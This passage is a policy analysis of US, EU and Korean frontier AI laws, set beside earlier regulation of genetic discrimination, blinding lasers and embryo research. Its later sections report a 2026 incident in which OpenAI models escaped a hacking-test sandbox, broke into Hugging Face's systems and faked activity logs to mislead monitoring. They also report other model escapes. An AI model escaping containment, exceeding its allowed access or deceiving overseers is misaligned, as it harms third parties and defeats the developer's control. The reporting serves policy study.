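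Having a bill already under way helped in the EU and South Korea but not in Canada. Having a text to copy helped in Illinois but has not yet been enough in Massachusetts. Acceptable duties come closest to distinguishing the American bills that became law from SB 1047, though Massachusetts had those too. The enacted laws also had a governor or a legislative majority willing to complete them, but that is nearly the same as saying they passed. With ten cases, many of them copied from one another, we can rule out simple explanations more easily than we can establish one.

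### How much evidence should a law need?

Proving the risk was the hardest of the four jobs to do without a disaster. Several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because there are no past cases to check them against. Bommasani and 16 other researchers took the milder view in 2024 that policy which commits a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

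Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these statements and reply to them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A system can also look safe until it fails, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did through nine successful flights. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect dangers that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to a company. They add that tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation by calling for more research.

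Their main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how a developer works and what it must record, like a nutrition label requirement. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, such as registration, risk assessment and incident reporting. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had nine of these fully in place, and that the United States and Britain had one each, a government AI institute.

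Opponents say that process rules have drawbacks too. In their letter on SB 53, three trade associations argued that confidential risk summaries could help attackers if they leaked, and that a developer might not know the facts of an incident within 15 days. They also warned that definitions of danger were too subjective for anyone to know what they had to report.

Legislators can also guess wrong about which models matter, and a process rule would then collect evidence about the wrong ones. New York's June 2025 bill covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. CSIS thinks this was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model released that January, and notes that a small but powerful model made in some other way would not have been covered. New York later dropped the provision.

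Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that leading developers had already promised to do much of what they propose. They also respond to the objection that reporting rules lead to heavier regulation. They argue that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that more regulation was needed, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

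That second reply is good, but the first is hard to reconcile with another part of their argument. They want the documents to be available to courts and the public, so that a developer that records a danger and ignores it can be held responsible. Rules that work this way change what companies do, and a company would be right to see them as more than paperwork. The demand for proof of marginal risk has a worse problem, because much of the evidence is inside the companies and those who want to wait for it rarely say how anyone else will get it.

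The two camps have moved closer together on disclosure. The California report, which Bommasani helped write, recommended policies that generate evidence, and Reason Foundation praised SB 53 for collecting information first. The camps still disagree about bans on release and compulsory safeguards. The American laws match this division almost exactly, since legislators kept the reporting requirements and dropped the bans and the shutdown requirement. Legislators never found proof as persuasive as a disaster, but they needed less proof because the laws required less.

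### Did the laws pass because they were cheap?

That suggests an explanation in which the laws passed because they placed little burden on the regulated companies, and the warnings and reports hardly mattered. The outcomes support this explanation, since CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to industry practice became law. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had worked with Wiener to "bring industry to the table".

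The laws also cover very few companies. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models that it estimated had passed 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS infers from this that SB 53's full duties would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since developers seldom publish their training compute and Anthropic described itself as a company the bill would govern, but the true number is still small.

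However, there is some evidence that companies had promised more than they were doing. According to CSIS, a 2025 review found that only three of seven leading developers reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm, and in another assessment the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. A company that has not kept its promises would have to do more to comply with a law that enforces them.

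Industry opposition does not show that SB 53 itself was expensive to comply with, because a company might oppose even a cheap law if it expects other states to pass different ones. Some trade groups urged Newsom to veto the bill, as Lima-Strong reported. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, quoted in *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency*, objected to "fragmented state‑by‑state approaches".

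The larger weakness of the deflating account is that it explains only why nobody blocked the laws. A light burden does not explain why a senator would write a bill, or a second one after a veto. It is also not enough to get a law passed, since Massachusetts had a bill that imposed little burden and Britain could have had one.

The account would be stronger if developers' safety documents changed little after the duties began, or if legislators' correspondence showed that companies had requested each of the weakening amendments. It would weaken if a state enacted a costly duty against the united opposition of the leading developers, or if a company delayed a release because its legally binding framework required it to.

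So far the account fits South Korea, California and New York's final text best. It fits Illinois less well because legislators there kept the audits, although Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. It fits the EU worst because negotiators there adopted binding duties over the objections of three of the EU's largest member states.

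## Have other risks been regulated before they caused harm?

Governments have sometimes regulated a danger before it did much harm, and many disasters change no law. The AI laws are therefore less unusual than they may seem.

### How often disasters lead to laws

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded how much harm each event did and how many people it might affect, then measured how much the political agenda grew around it. His main finding, according to the Scholars Strategy Network profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, was that more damage and more news coverage went with more attention, but the internal politics of each field made a substantial difference. The study measured attention, so it doesn't give the share of disasters that led to a law.

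The difference between fields is clearest for earthquakes and hurricanes. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture, listed 15 American laws and programmes from 1933 to 1994 beside the earthquakes that he thought had prompted them. Five followed the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, and two Californian laws followed an earthquake in Mexico City. He could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with a comparable influence on state policy. (The list starts from laws, so earthquakes that changed nothing are missing from it.)

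Birkland's explanation is mostly that earthquakes had a large community of engineers and seismologists who wanted a national programme and could offer technical fixes. The main remedy for hurricane damage was to restrict building on land where people wanted to build, and fewer experts were pressing for it. Earthquakes also strike without warning, which he thought made people dread them more.

News coverage shows a similar contrast between hurricanes and earthquakes. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland counted *New York Times* stories about each from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of the 376 hurricane stories concerned no particular storm, while 210 of the 345 earthquake stories concerned no particular earthquake, and many of those discussed the risk of a future one. A problem that stays in the news between disasters is less dependent on the next disaster for a place on the agenda.

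A law passed after a disaster may do little to prevent the next one. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the main US federal programme for reducing future disaster damage spent less than 2% as much as the government spent on general disaster relief. Communities could get the money only after a disaster, although experts agreed that prevention should come first. Birkland cites a study that found four dollars of benefit for every dollar spent on prevention, but relief was more rewarding politically.

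Some events fail to change policy because people cannot agree on what caused them. Birkland found that after the 1999 Columbine school shooting, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress passed harsher penalties and funding for school security because these were the easiest measures to pass. DeLeo and colleagues add that on highly divisive issues, rival groups may flood the debate with their own explanations to keep others off the agenda.

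By most accounts, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody and did no visible damage, so the industry could tell Congress that the safety systems had worked. A developer could make the same argument after an AI near miss.

A law can also follow a disaster without anyone having learned much from it. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* sorts official responses into five patterns, only one of which combines a thorough investigation with changes based on its findings. His example is NASA's response to the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The USA Patriot Act, by contrast, passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years.

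The broadest test of whether disasters bring reform is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which compared the natural hazards that 85 countries suffered in 2007–2011 with changes in their policies for reducing disaster risk up to 2015. Governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. Scores rose in 63 countries, but countries with more frequent or more severe disasters improved no more than the others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. A government that had just handled a flood badly might score itself more honestly, so the result does not rule out a modest effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that disasters reliably force reform.

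### How governments act on forecasts

In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, a study of how governments act in advance, the Bentley University political scientist Rob DeLeo defines an "anticipatory problem" as one that people expect will cause harm in the future and whose possible severity worries them now. The book covers American policy on nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming.

Case counts and other indicators of disease lead officials to prepare only if somebody persuades them that a small number today is a sign of a much larger one later. DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, found that how quickly cases build up has opposite effects on attention and legislation.

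When cases of a disease rise quickly, officials pay attention but pass few laws. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, advocates had too little time to prepare proposals and build support.

When cases accumulate slowly, officials often ignore them, as Congress largely ignored the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. But if officials do take notice, a substantial new law is more likely. Small outbreaks of bird flu in Southeast Asia from 2004 to 2007 gave American advocates years to push for legislation. Although no bird flu pandemic came in those years, Congress passed one law that protected makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs from lawsuits, and another that put the health department in charge of the federal response to health emergencies.

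This account rests on a few outbreaks in one country, but it fits the AI laws fairly well. Worrying test results built up over several years, which gave sponsors time to draft bills, lose and try again. Illinois moved faster, within weeks of the news of Mythos, but California and New York had already done the slow work of developing this kind of law.

The comparison is weaker for the indicators. DeLeo notes that people seldom dispute counts of disease cases but constantly argue over measures of the economy or the climate. AI evaluations belong with the disputed measures. Bird flu indicators also counted real deaths, because the disease was already killing people in Asia, whereas a model's score on a biology test does not measure harm that has already happened.

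Anticipatory policy is also hard to defend afterwards. DeLeo told Murphy in *Getting Ready for Disaster* that nobody could tell how good the bird flu plans were, because no outbreak had tested them. Supporters of the AI laws will have the same difficulty if no catastrophe occurs.

### Genetic discrimination

When cheap DNA tests became likely, many Americans feared that an employer or health insurer would use the results against them. A healthy woman with a gene linked to breast cancer might be unable to get a job or affordable insurance. In 1995, Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill to restrict health insurers, and President George W. Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in May 2008. The final votes were 95–0 in the Senate and 414–1 in the House.

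Genetic discrimination was rare but had happened before the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) was passed. The Act's findings cite a lawsuit against Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a federal research centre in California, over its testing of employees, including for the sickle cell trait. In 2001 a federal agency sued the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway for secretly ordering genetic tests on workers with wrist injuries, and the railway later settled for $2.2 million. By the test used here for the AI laws, GINA is a doubtful example of a law without a triggering incident, because its findings, unlike those of California's SB 53, cite a specific case of the kind of harm it regulates.

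The main argument for GINA, however, was that people were refusing genetic tests and staying out of medical research because they feared discrimination. Scientists and patients' groups made this argument to Congress. The fear was already causing harm, even if most of the feared discrimination had not occurred. Employers' groups resisted, and the House failed to take up versions that the Senate had passed unanimously in 2003 and 2005. The bill advanced after the House changed hands in 2007.

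The Act is binding but narrow. Workers can sue, and the largest employers face damages of up to $300,000 per person on top of lost pay. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where a company has more to lose from not knowing a customer's genetic risks.

Supporters of South Korea's AI law made a similar argument about public trust. But unlike an engineered epidemic, genetic discrimination harms one identifiable person at a time, and a court can put it right afterwards.

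### Blinding laser weapons

By the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could build one to permanently blind an enemy. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held a series of meetings with doctors, lawyers and laser specialists, and campaigned for a ban. In October 1995, governments adopted the ban as a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons.

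No army had been confirmed to have used a weapon designed to blind people permanently, although range-finding lasers had injured eyes by accident. But a Chinese state company was already offering for sale a portable laser that could damage eyesight from a long distance. The US defence department opposed a ban until September 1995, when it gave way under pressure from members of Congress and Human Rights Watch. Generals also had a reason to agree to a ban, because cheap blinding weapons would have threatened their own soldiers and pilots.

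The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It binds the more than 100 states that have joined it, but it has no inspectors or penalties and does not forbid developing the weapons. Few armies had bought such weapons, and all could keep the lasers they relied on, because the protocol does not cover range-finders and guidance systems that blind someone incidentally.

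Of these cases, the ban on blinding lasers is the least like AI. A government can ban lasers built to blind and still allow lasers built to measure distance, because they are separate devices. But the same frontier model may help one person research vaccines and another make a pathogen. The frontier rules in the five AI laws therefore ban no type of model, and they require paperwork that the laser protocol did not.

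### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The technique produced spare embryos that scientists could experiment on, and no British law specifically covered such research. People feared that researchers would grow human embryos to later and later stages, clone them or mix them with animals. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, roughly when the first trace of a body axis appears.

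How much harm had occurred depends on one's view of embryos. Opponents thought that each experiment destroyed a human being, so in their view the harm was already happening. The later-stage experiments that worried a wider public were not yet possible, because scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about a week. They did not come close to the limit until 2016.

Parliament nearly banned embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238–66 for a private member's bill that would have done so, but the bill ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional body then set up a voluntary licensing scheme, and scientists and patients began to campaign for the research. In April 1990, days before the decisive debate, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened for inherited disease. The Commons backed the research 364–193.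 Evidence of benefit seems to have influenced the vote more than evidence of harm did.

The Warnock report also covered surrogacy, on which Parliament acted after an incident. In January 1985, newspapers reported that a British woman, Kim Cotton, had been paid to bear a child for another couple. Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies by July, but it did not pass the embryo rules, which the same report had recommended, until November 1990. The surrogacy law was much shorter and less divisive, but the incident plainly sped it up.

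The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act is much stricter than any of the AI laws. It bans research on human embryos without a licence, and keeping an embryo past the time limit can lead to ten years in prison.

This is still the closest of the three cases to AI. In both, experts did preparatory work, a voluntary scheme came before the law, and researchers accepted regulation partly because a harsher bill had nearly passed. Both laws also set a numerical limit that constrained few people when it was adopted. But a compute threshold goes out of date, whereas two weeks of development means the same in every laboratory and decade. The 14-day rule also limits the feared activity itself, while a compute threshold limits a proxy for it.

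### Why these laws passed

| | Genetic discrimination, US | Blinding lasers | Embryo research, UK | Frontier AI, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal to adoption | 1995–2008 | 1986–1995 | 1984–1990 | 2024–2025 |
| What the regulated side kept or gained | More people willing to take tests | All other military lasers | Legal protection for research | Freedom to write its own safety rules |
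| Clear line | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a proxy |
| Expert groundwork | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strongest sanction | Damages | None in the protocol | Ten years in prison | $1 million per violation |

These early laws gave the people with the most practical stake in the technology something they wanted. Geneticists got more willing patients, militaries kept their laser range-finders, and embryologists got a law that made their work legitimate. This describes the cases better than saying that the laws hurt few interests, which fits the laser ban well and GINA partly, but not embryo research, which bitterly divided Britain. Leading AI developers likewise got rules close to their existing practice, along with some assurance that rivals would have to follow them.

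A clear line and an expert text have helped, but they are not enough to get a law passed. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, a US presidential commission recommended in 1997 that Congress ban the cloning of human babies. The line was clear, and hardly anyone defended cloning babies. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but these also covered cloning embryos for research, and the Senate never passed either. Experts had reported on global warming for decades, and its indicators had steadily worsened, when the House passed a bill to cap American emissions in 2009. The bill would have imposed costs on much of the economy, and it did not pass the Senate.

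California also moved much faster than governments in the earlier cases, signing SB 53 less than 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced. Its lighter duties probably explain much of the difference. Britain took six years to arrive at a licensing system, and no American state has tried to license frontier models in that sense.

GINA, the laser protocol and the embryo law are well known because they passed, so they cannot show how often governments act in time. To estimate that, a researcher would have to collect the serious warnings made in some period, including those that came to nothing, and count how many led to a law before the harm occurred. The researcher would also need to decide in advance how much earlier harm a case could involve and still count, since even these three cases differ in that respect.

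## What happened when an incident came in July 2026?

Ten days after Illinois enacted the last of the five laws, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of its infrastructure. The attack turned out to have come from OpenAI models that had left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

### The intrusion and the harm it did

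Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection of the hack to earlier that week. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Some later accounts mistakenly date the hack to late July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in it.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It later let two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, review the models' behaviour, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They found that about 700 AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, had joined the attack. At OpenAI's request, the two organisations agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated,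 so outsiders know much less about what the company knew, and when, than about what the models did.

The known damage was small. The models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it was still checking whether they had reached any customer or partner data. On 28 July OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts on other online services. Neither company reported any injuries.

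The Hugging Face hack came about in a way that matches the dangers in the American laws more closely than any earlier incident. People had directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, but in the Hugging Face case they had only set the test. The hack was still far too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

It also meets most of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, harmed an identifiable company, and showed that greater harm was possible. It is unclear whether it meets the remaining criterion, that the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities but did not disclose when that contact began.

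Headlines described the models as "rogue", and experts disagreed about whether the word was accurate. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejected it. He said the system had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He did not think the models had developed malicious goals, but he said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

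The two men disagree more about whom to blame than about the facts. Calling a model a cheat rather than rogue shifts attention from the model to the people who set and supervised the test. Stephen Casper, who had argued for process rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, told Stokel-Walker that the models did not seem to have been well contained or well monitored. A legislature does not need to settle who is to blame, because a law can require developers to keep control of their models regardless of why a model might escape.

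The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the hack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within weeks. On 4 September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. By November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" of this sort. Some of the increase probably came from companies looking harder at their own records after July.

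### Why California's law required no report

California's legislature held a hearing on the hack on 10 August. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that legislators had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

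Two of SB 53's four reporting triggers, stolen model weights and loss of control, apply only when someone is hurt. Nobody had been, so neither applied, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models for a time. A third trigger, harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, may have applied, since the hack did some harm and happened in one of the ways the law lists. The office's conclusion implies a narrower reading, under which losses must first reach the statutory level.

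The office's answer looks less secure on the deception trigger, which requires no injury. SB 53 excludes tests designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. METR and Redwood found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to mislead the developer's monitoring. The law also requires the deception to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test does not. METR and Redwood published in late August, so Snow's answer may have been reasonable given what officials knew at the hearing.

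Earlier drafts of these laws would have covered the hack more easily. Before its last amendments, SB 53 covered a loss of control even if it caused no injury. New York's June 2025 bill covered risky behaviour by a model acting on its own, which closely describes the Hugging Face hack. The amendments to SB 53 left a gap in California's law, and New York and Illinois later adopted California's wording, so all three states ended up with much the same gap.

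SB 53's other duties still applied to OpenAI, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The public learned of the hack because the victim announced it and OpenAI then came forward. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often other developers had lost control of a model and kept quiet.

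### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local in September that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because it could be triggered in several ways. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right about his first bill.

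Wiener is probably correct about reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and such incidents included a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested. OpenAI could have argued that stealing some data and credentials did not make mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage more likely, but that would have been hard to argue about models that had just broken into a company nobody had asked them to attack. The bill would also have applied only to models above its thresholds for computing power and cost. The models in the hack probably exceeded both, though OpenAI has not published the figures.

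It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. The bill would have required developers to assess a model for critical harm before releasing it, but OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, which OpenAI evidently could, since it deactivated the prototype after the incident. But the company had failed to notice soon enough what the models were doing, or to act on what it noticed.

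SB 1047's cybersecurity duties and outside audits might have helped more, though a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to take extra measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state AI policy about two years ahead, but neither claim can be tested.

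In 2024, eight members of Congress from California who opposed the bill wrote to Newsom, calling its concerns "hypothetical". After the hack, most of them declined to comment or did not reply to Mission Local. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna blamed the incident on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and argued that a federal institute should regulate the method.

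### What governments did next

Governments and companies proposed a great deal in the four months after the hack, but little of it became law.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act, in Congress | Proposed |
| 10 August | California's AI Cyber Defense Program | Executive action |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 | Company's request |
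| 9 September | California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside verifiers and auditors | Enacted |
| 18 September | Newsom orders advice on stronger safety laws | Executive action |
| 18 November | California publishes its recommendations | Proposed |
| 19 November | House members form an AI safety caucus | New group, no law |

On the day of the hearing, the Governor of California (2026) announced a cyber defence programme that aims to protect the state's own systems and critical infrastructure but places no duty on AI developers.

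On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for AI companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that 18 days later OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

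The rules OpenAI requested would fill much of the gap that the hack exposed, but they also suited the company. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, as saying that such rules could protect established companies from smaller rivals that cannot absorb the cost. Kimura conceded that the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier about burdens on early-stage companies. However, SB 53's revenue threshold would spare most start-ups unless legislators changed it.

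California's legislature had only ten days left in its session and did not make the change. It passed two bills on auditing, which Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent organisations to assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the registry must exist by January 2029, and from then on unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they would create rules specific to California while national and international standards were still developing.

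StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying that recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards. But legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, well over a year before the hack. As in Kingdon's account, the proposals were ready before the problem gained attention. The two laws regulate auditors but do not require any frontier developer to hire one, so they will matter most if California later requires audits, as Illinois law will from 2028. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) adds that Connecticut and Virginia had already enacted laws on independent verification.

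Newsom went further on 18 September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the largest developers' laboratories;
- having outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover the recently reported losses of control.

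The first three revive or extend parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The order did not change developers' duties, because a governor cannot amend a statute.

The recommendations that followed in November were stronger than SB 1047 in some respects. They proposed that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check compliance during training as well as before release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for containing a model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

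Only the legislature can turn most of this into law. In September, Newsom had suggested calling a special session. In November, AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier AI audits, was still urging him to call one or to use his existing powers. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Legislators also seemed willing to act. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes them questioning company executives and experts at a hearing in late October.

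In New York, the RAISE Act's duties had not yet taken effect. On 3 September, Alex Bores, who wrote the Act, joined Wiener and other lawmakers in calling on frontier companies to slow development, but the call had no legal force. The Act's new office could still issue regulations in response to the hack.

The EU's main change that summer was the start of the Commission's power to fine model providers. It took effect 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had set the date in 2024, so it was not a response. Britain also produced proposals that autumn but passed no law.

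### Congress talks

The two late-July bills had little competition at first, but by mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of measures to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). CBS News reports in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

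Lawmakers agreed that something should be done but could not agree on a bill. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, describe bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, with OpenAI as their strongest supporter. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. Johnson played down his role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but no quick way to do it.

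The White House remained opposed, and President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". WilmerHale notes that leading AI executives met him in Washington at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation. Some developers were therefore supporting mandatory rules in Sacramento while industry leaders accepted voluntary ones in Washington. A company might want binding rules and still settle for what a hostile administration will allow, so the two positions are not necessarily inconsistent. But the difference gives legislators reason to judge developers by the bills they support when a vote is close.

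The clearest sign of movement in Congress came on 19 November, after the midterm elections, when 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety. Wheatley (2026) counts seven Republicans among them in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. The members cited the Hugging Face hack and the escapes that Anthropic had reported. The caucus plans to draft and endorse bills, and to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members after serious incidents. Such briefings could speed up the next response, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to attend, and members of Congress who demanded records from OpenAI over the summer had received little.

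By the start of December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had said in August that a national law might come in early 2027, when the new Congress would take office.

### What caused the surge in September?

On 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Kuang (2026) writes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the resignation set off a panic and that Coxon's former colleagues quickly agreed with him. Several industry leaders then endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

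The first federal bills, the Sacramento hearing, OpenAI's request, the lawmakers' joint call for a slowdown and the legislature's votes on the audit bills all came before Coxon resigned. Newsom's executive order, the House Democrats' demand and most of the reports of pressure on Congress came afterwards. The hack must therefore explain the earlier activity, while his resignation may explain much of what followed.

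The two causes are also connected. Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher had left in February without setting off anything comparable. Coxon's warning was more alarming, but it also reached people who had just spent seven weeks reading about models that escaped their tests. Kuang writes that the hacks seemed to confirm what researchers had feared. Without the hacks, many politicians would probably have treated the resignation as one employee's opinion. California's emergency office had treated the hacks as a cybersecurity story in August, and they might have remained one if the resignation had not followed.

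The effect of new capabilities is harder to separate from that of the incident, since weaker models could not have carried out the hack. In August, OpenAI paused some work on a model called Astra because it had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber risk. Newsom's order also cites apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons. Capability gains had worried officials for months, but Washington had responded to the news of Mythos in April with only a voluntary testing scheme. This suggests that a demonstration of capability was not enough to produce September's level of activity, although concern may simply have been building up.

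The midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians another reason to be seen to act. Wiener was a candidate, and Kuang describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028. But the recommendations and the caucus both came two weeks after the vote, when a purely electoral motive should have faded. Electoral motives explain Newsom's language about Trump better than they explain the substance of his order.

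Two of the proposals, to extend SB 53 to models in testing and to count losses of control that injure nobody, address specific failures that the hack exposed. The kill switch and the outside audits were older ideas from SB 1047, and advocates would have wanted them whatever had happened that summer. The incident seems to have prompted the new proposals and made the older ones respectable again, while the resignation made both more urgent.

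### What changed, and how fast

The incident changed how officials justified regulation. SB 53's findings named no event, but Newsom's order cites models that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. If California passes a law based on the order, that law will have a triggering incident by the test used for the earlier five laws, because without the hacks its sponsors would lose a main part of their case.

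The incident also drew attention to the period before a model's release, which existing laws treat lightly. The Next Web quotes Calvin as saying that policymakers still found it a new idea that a model could be dangerous before release. The state laws require summaries of the risks from internal use, but their transparency reports are tied to release. After July, a legislator who wanted to regulate models in testing could cite a real case.

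The duties of frontier developers had changed far less. By late November, California had not changed its reporting definition since the day of the hack, so an identical incident would probably still have gone unreported. The only new statutes California passed in response created auditors and verifiers, but no frontier developer had to hire them yet.

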